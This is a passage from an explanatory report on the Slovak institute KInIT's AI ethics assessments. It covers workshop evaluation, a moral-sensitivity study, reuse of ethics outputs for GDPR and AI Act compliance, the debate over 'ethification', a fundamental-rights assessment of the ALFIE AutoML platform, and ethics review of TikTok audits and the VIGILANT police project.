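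Most of the remaining evidence comes from client statements that KInIT chose to publish. A senior developer at Xolution said that she now better understood how X-bot affects people, and the company's technical chief called the workshops "a real eye-opener". Elv.ai's chief technical officer, Miroslava Filčáková, said that the facilitators had put into words worries her team could not express precisely, which helped the company understand what it needed to change. These statements suggest that the participants learned something, but they come from satisfied clients and do not describe any completed changes.

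### Judging assessments by what participants learn

In their 2024 abstract, Gavornik and Podroužek propose to judge the workshops by the participants' ethical sensitivity, which consists of recognition (noticing an ethical issue), particularisation (working out what it involves in the case at hand) and judgement (deciding what to do). For example, a developer at a company like Elv.ai might first notice that hiding comments can be unjust. She would then find out whose comments the software wrongly hides, perhaps those of people who write in dialect, and decide whether to retrain it or send such comments to a human.

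The idea comes from virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character and practical wisdom more than on rules. Gavornik and Podroužek still want to use principles, but think developers need practice in applying them. Under their proposal, KInIT could also test participants before and after a workshop without revealing anything about a client's product.

Becoming more sensitive to ethical problems can be unpleasant. Rattay, Vakkuri and Rozendaal studied how a large European city's administration adopted an ethics toolkit. They found that moral awareness, though necessary, also caused practitioners moral stress, which neither the toolkit's designers nor the organisation had considered. A developer who sees a problem but has no power to fix it may be worse off than before, so researchers studying KInIT's workshops should also ask what participants could do with their new awareness.

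### The SensAI study of moral sensitivity

KInIT continued this work in SensAI, a project that ran from January 2025 to June 2026. According to KInIT's *SensAI*, one aim was to assess how AI practitioners recognise, understand and address ethical dilemmas. The results are in *Záverečná výskumná správa o modelovaní morálnej citlivosti tvorcov systémov AI*, KInIT's final report on the moral sensitivity of people who create AI systems. The researchers reviewed the literature, defined moral sensitivity and analysed 29 existing instruments that measure it or related abilities in fields such as medicine, education and engineering. They did not study a sample of developers.

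The researchers divide moral sensitivity into seven components: being aware of a moral issue, sensing its importance, framing the problem, taking the perspective of others, resolving conflicts between values, foreseeing consequences and judging what to do. After comparing moral sensitivity with three models of practical wisdom, they conclude that it is a separate professional skill. It prepares people to act responsibly but does not guarantee that they will.

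None of the 29 instruments suits AI developers as it stands. Many tests present one person with an immediate choice. In the Moral Competence Test, for example, a doctor decides whether to help a dying patient end his life, and respondents rate the arguments for and against. Developers work in teams, with responsibility spread across many people, and may never meet the people their system harms. Moral questions, such as which data to use, can also look purely technical.

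KInIT reports that in its workshops on smart electricity meters, developers often described their worries at first as matters of security or privacy, and saw the deeper moral issues only after guided reflection. This is the closest the team comes to published evidence that facilitators make a difference. The smart-meter study lists 19 concerns, but it drew on a literature review as well as workshops with an electricity supplier, so the total does not show how many the participants discovered themselves.

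Of the 29 instruments, 23 use short scenarios, 13 use rating scales and 11 use interviews or similar methods. The researchers think the best one to adapt is the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, which is based on scenarios from engineering projects. Participants rate ethical considerations on a five-point scale, choose the four most important and discuss their choices. The instrument covers six of the seven components but leaves out foresight. This is a serious gap for AI because, as the researchers stress, its harms may appear long after the decisions that caused them.

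The researchers therefore propose a combined method with four steps. A developer would read a realistic scenario about an AI system, identify the people affected and the values in conflict, rank these considerations by importance, and explain the reasoning in an interview or group discussion. The researchers have not yet tried the method on anyone.

If KInIT uses the method to evaluate its own workshops, it will have to guard against teaching to the test. The workshops train people to list stakeholders and risks, which the test would also ask them to do, so participants could score higher simply because they have learned the format. A fairer trial would test them on an unfamiliar kind of system some months after the last meeting and compare them with a similar group that had discussed ALTAI without facilitators. It would also need to check the product, because a developer can give excellent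 answers about a fictional system and still not complete the tasks for the real one.

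## Legal and fundamental-rights assessments, and ethics review of research projects

A company that finishes KInIT's workshops has a stakeholder analysis, a map of its data flows and a risk matrix. It may need much of the same information again when the law requires an assessment. Gavornik and colleagues argue that KInIT's additions to ALTAI are "highly compatible" with EU data protection law and with the AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote in 2022. The additions fit some legal duties better than others.

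### Reusing the results in a DPIA

Article 35(7) of the GDPR lists four parts that every DPIA must contain. KInIT's documents help with three of them.

| Required part | What KInIT's procedure supplies | What the controller still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing and its purposes | The data map, with sources, flows and sharing | The purpose of each operation |
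| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | No specific document | Reasons why the aim requires this data and why a less intrusive method would not do |
| An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms | The risk matrix | The particular rights at stake |
| Measures to address the risks | The countermeasures in the matrix | Security measures and proof of compliance with the GDPR |

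Gavornik and colleagues mention necessity and proportionality but do not match any of their tools to either. KInIT uses its workshops to look for ways to make a given product less harmful, whereas a DPIA must also assess whether the processing is justified. An office that wants face scans at its door, for example, would have to explain why key cards are not enough.

The stakeholder analysis helps with a separate duty under Article 35(9), which requires the controller, where appropriate, to ask the people whose data it processes, or their representatives, for their views. The analysis helps the controller identify whom to ask, but it is not a substitute for consulting them.

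KInIT also tends to work with the company that makes the software, but the controller is responsible for carrying out a DPIA. For facial recognition at an airport, the controller is normally the airport. The airport could start from the software maker's risk matrix, but it would have to score the risks again for its own building and passengers.

### Reusing the results under the AI Act

Most of the draft articles that Gavornik and colleagues cite kept their numbers in the final Act, but post-market monitoring moved from Article 61 to Article 72. The draft did not include the fundamental rights assessment that is now in Article 27.

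| Duty for high-risk systems | Final article | Most useful KInIT document |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks throughout the system's life | 9 | Risk matrix |
| Checking the quality of data and looking for bias | 10 | Data map |
| Human oversight | 14 | Risk matrix |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment by certain deployers | 27 | Stakeholder analysis and risk matrix |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | All three, as background |
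| Monitoring the system after sale | 72 | Stakeholder analysis |

The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The GDPR's duty to carry out a DPIA has applied since 2018.

Gavornik and colleagues describe the conformity assessment as more like a DPIA than it is. They include "an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects" among its steps, but that wording comes from the GDPR, and the Act's procedure for internal checks has no such step. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The procedure addresses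 risks to fundamental rights through Article 9, one of the requirements that the documentation has to cover.

An ethics-based assessment therefore cannot prove compliance. For example, KInIT's published matrix for facial recognition proposes courses for operators who trust the machine too much. This fits Article 14, which requires that people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of this tendency. But for remote biometric identification, the article also generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could carry out every countermeasure in the matrix and still break this rule.

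### Whether ethics improves compliance

Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavornik (2023), in *On defense of “ethification” of law*, make the general case for combining legal and ethics-based assessments. Ethification is the spread of moral principles into legal discourse, including research, the governance of innovation and binding rules for industry. They argue that organisations often leave ethics out when they adopt new technology, although including it could benefit both them and society. In their view, ethics-based assessments already fit what the GDPR and the draft AI Act require.

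Their example is facial recognition, which would need both a DPIA and a conformity assessment. They apply KInIT's stakeholder analysis, data map and risk matrix to it and conclude that these tools provide insights beyond the regulatory requirements.

The 2022 matrix gives an idea of how much an ethical assessment can add to a legal one. One risk it lists is that people do not know why a place uses facial recognition, but the GDPR already requires controllers to tell people why they process their data. Another is that people cannot avoid the scan. The law already calls for a real alternative if the operator relies on consent, because consent is valid only if people are free to refuse. The ethical assessment goes further when the operator relies on another legal ground, since the law may not then require a second entrance. The matrix also counts society among those affected, while a DPIA concentrates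 on risks to individuals.

So ethics adds something, though less than the list of risks suggests. A worked example also cannot show that companies comply better after such an assessment. That would require comparing them with similar companies that had taken only legal advice.

### The case against ethification

Other scholars see ethification as a threat to legal protection. *The ‘Ethification’ of ICT Governance* (Van Dijk, Casiraghi and Gutwirth, 2021) describes ethics as a "normative glue" that holds together groups with different interests. It also argues that ethics is presented as autonomous from the law while blurring the boundary between the two.

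Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020), in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, had already warned that this could weaken existing legal safeguards. Supporters of ethics often present it as flexible and the law as slow, which can make voluntary principles look like a reasonable substitute for legislation. Van Dijk and Casiraghi also quote the European Commission's description of ethical AI as "a win-win proposition" that gives European companies a competitive advantage. But if ethics must be profitable for companies to adopt it, it offers little protection when respecting people's rights costs them money.

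In *The “Ethification” of Artificial Intelligence*, Casiraghi (2024) studied research ethics committees, expert groups and standardisation bodies in the EU. He found that ethics often becomes a technocratic exercise without the checks and balances of ordinary technology regulation, and he wants ethics to have a smaller or more openly political role. ALTAI came from such an expert group, and the public has no say in what KInIT's workshops decide.

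Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, finds five weaknesses in ethics by design: it lacks enforcement, ethical values do not always correspond to legal rights, ethical theories conflict, nobody has the authority to end a dispute, and there is no settled procedure for balancing one value against another. Participants in the workshop on Elv.ai's comment moderation faced the last two. They could debate free speech and misinformation at length, but only a court or regulator can give a binding answer.

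Moraes prefers legal protection by design, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's idea that developers should build legally required safeguards into a system while leaving people able to contest its decisions. One of his examples is the cookie banner, which is meant to let people decide how a website uses their data. But many banners steer people into accepting more than they need to, which shows the idea's limits. Legal duties, too, can become a formality. Moraes still sees a complementary role for ethics.

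That brings him fairly close to Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavornik, who defend ethics as an addition to legal duties. The critics mainly fear that ethics will replace those duties. This is a reasonable fear while the high-risk rules are on hold, because a company can advertise an ethics-based assessment without yet having to meet the Act's requirements.

### KInIT's proposal for a binding ethical assessment

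KInIT's *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, by Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues, responded to the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act. It proposed mentioning ALTAI in the recitals and amending Article 43 to require providers to assess ethical risks as part of the conformity assessment. Under that change, a provider that skipped the ethical assessment could not have sold its system lawfully.

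The proposal would have addressed the complaint about enforcement, but someone would still have had to define what counts as an adequate ethical assessment, since ALTAI has no pass mark. The duty would also have created demand for workshops like KInIT's.

The final Act did not adopt it. Recital 27 refers to the seven principles of the Ethics Guidelines, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that may draw on them. The legislators put rights into the binding text instead. Under Article 9, providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 27 adds the separate assessment by deployers. A provider therefore has to consider whether its system discriminates, but does not have to consider every harm that could come up in a KInIT workshop, such as workers losing their skills.

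The team's other requests had mixed results:

- **Remote biometrics:** Mesarčík and colleagues opposed a general ban and wanted strict rules instead. The Act bans only some uses, chiefly real-time identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, and treats most other remote identification as high-risk. This is close to what they asked for.
- **Deepfakes:** they wanted these classed as high-risk, since people may believe a fake even when it carries a label. The Act relies mainly on labelling.
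- **Fines for public authorities:** they wanted as few exemptions as possible, because 21 member states had used a similar option in the GDPR to exclude or change such penalties. The Act still lets each state decide how far to fine its own authorities.

### The fundamental rights assessment of ALFIE

In 2026 KInIT carried out its own rights assessment as part of the SensAI project. ALFIE, a European research project, is building a platform for automated machine learning (AutoML). A user uploads a dataset, and the platform selects, trains and evaluates a model. People without much technical knowledge can therefore build systems that affect others, such as one that screens a company's business partners.

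KInIT's *Výskumná správa o posúdení dopadu ALFIE Automl systému na ľudské práva*, a research report in Slovak, names no individual authors. The institute was assessing a project in which it is a partner, and it leads two parts of the ALFIE platform, the core that coordinates workflows and the gateway that handles access and security. The assessors used project documents, interviews with researchers working on the system and their own expert judgement. They do not report interviewing anyone whose data the platform might process.

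They followed HRESIA, a method by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, and took the rights from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The method starts with questions about the system's functions, data, users and safeguards. The assessors then score each right from 1 to 4 on the probability of harm, the share of people exposed, the seriousness of the restriction and the effort needed to reverse it. One table combines the first two scores into a likelihood, and another combines the last two into a severity. The results below show the four scores in brackets, in that order.

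| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 5, medium (3 and 2) | 5, medium (2 and 3) | Medium |
| Private and family life | 5, medium (3 and 2) | 8, high (3 and 3) | High |
| Protection of personal data | 5, medium (3 and 2) | 8, high (3 and 3) | High |
| Non-discrimination | 3, medium (2 and 2) | 5, medium (2 and 3) | Medium |

Unlike KInIT's matrix for companies, HRESIA defines every score and shows how to combine them, so readers can check the results.

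The concern about dignity is that people may be subject to a model whose design no human chose. ALFIE's users cannot control the choice of model or its settings. The platform checks for bias only on request, and its separate ethical assessment does not cover fundamental rights.

Private life and data protection scored highest because the platform trains on whatever users upload. The developers acknowledged that it will process any personal data in those files and that they have no procedure to detect, flag or stop this. Nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the platform, although one existed for a driver-monitoring system among its test cases. Once a model has learned from someone's medical history, deleting the file does not remove what it learned, so the developers might have to delete the model and train a new one.

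On discrimination, the assessors found that the platform picks models for their overall performance. A model can score well on average and still fail much more often for one ethnic group. The automated bias check may even increase this risk if users take it as proof that a model is fair.

The medium score for discrimination is probably too low. The assessors chose it because the harm depends on what a user builds, but they state that the restriction would be high or very high in every known ALFIE test case. Raising that one score from 2 to 3 would raise severity from 5 to 8 and the overall impact to high, the same as for privacy. KInIT warns that the method leaves room for subjectivity and that the real impact may be greater than scored.

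It recommends that developers of AutoML systems check every dataset for personal data before training, make the bias check compulsory, and treat fairness as a goal equal to performance. They should also explain which model the system chose and why, and state who is legally responsible for the data. It advises users to choose a suitable measure of fairness before training, test the results for different groups, and keep a human in charge of serious decisions.

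KInIT wants to put the users' duties into the terms of use, but it observes that the intended users probably lack the expertise to detect discrimination. The terms could therefore make people responsible for something they cannot do. The developers' duties look more promising for that reason, and KInIT's role in the project may help it press for them. KInIT does not report whether ALFIE has adopted any of them.

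### Ethics review of the TikTok audits

Ethics can have more force in research than in business. Van Dijk and Casiraghi point out that a funder can refuse a grant or block a payment if researchers break its ethical rules. KInIT's audits of TikTok went through an internal ethics review.

The audits used bots that posed as ordinary users. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments on how the platform personalises its feed. They found that watching a video now influenced recommendations more than liking it or following its creator, which contradicted the earlier results. They all work at KInIT, and they thank Mesarčík, Podroužek and Katarína Marcinčinová for ethical and legal help.

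*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026), a KInIT paper that Mesarčík co-wrote, examines how TikTok advertises to minors. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only promotions that someone pays the platform to show. The researchers analysed three pairs of accounts, each with one supposed 16- or 17-year-old and one young adult with the same interest. Over ten days in December 2025, only 4 of the 28 formal adverts shown to the minors matched their interests, compared with 217 of the 237 other commercial items, such as influencers' promotions.

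Both studies used bots, which may violate TikTok's terms of service. Both papers argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks. That reading is open to dispute, because the article obliges very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data but does not expressly allow researchers to create false accounts.

Bots can also affect other people, because their views and likes may help a video spread. Mosnar and colleagues used few bots, concentrated on popular videos where a few extra views hardly matter, and afterwards undid whatever they could. They collected only public metadata, such as titles and hashtags. Solarova and colleagues also used few bots, but they needed still images from the videos so that an AI model could identify adverts. They checked a sample of the model's labels by hand without outside help, citing ethical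 standards and researchers' well-being.

An ethics committee approved the project behind the 2026 paper in December 2024, and the researchers took part in four ethics assessment workshops with ethics and legal experts. Participants identified problems and proposed mitigations, but the paper does not specify which safeguards came from the workshops. Readers can still learn more from it than from the company cases, because the safeguards are public and other researchers can criticise them.

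### VIGILANT

VIGILANT, an EU-funded project, developed a platform that helps police investigate crime linked to disinformation. The platform collects and analyses text, images and video from social media and websites. The risks are considerable because much false speech is legal and people may say less online if they think the police are watching.

KInIT worked mainly on collecting content and detecting disinformation automatically. According to KInIT's *VIGILANT*, it was also to contribute to the ethical framework, though this does not make it the framework's sole or leading author. Podroužek and Mesarčík were on its team. As with ALFIE, the institute helped build the technology as well as set ethical standards for it.

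*Vital IntelliGence to Investigate ILlegAl DisiNformaTion*, an entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes the plan for the framework. The framework was to follow the principles of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with particular attention to human control, privacy, transparency, unfair profiling, and effects on democracy and free expression. It would also consider export controls and dual use, the possibility that someone might use the tool for other purposes. Accountability is not among the priorities, although someone wrongly drawn into an investigation would need to know who was responsible.

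The project also planned ethics guidelines for police leaders deciding whether to adopt the platform. These would report the results of an ethics impact assessment and suggest ways to reduce the remaining risks. The Dutch research organisation TNO, rather than KInIT, developed a separate manual on responding to disinformation. It appeared in October 2025, when the project was almost over and had worked with 13 police authorities, according to ADAPT Centre's *VIGILANT Project Launches Disinformation Response Manual for Law Enforcement* (2025).
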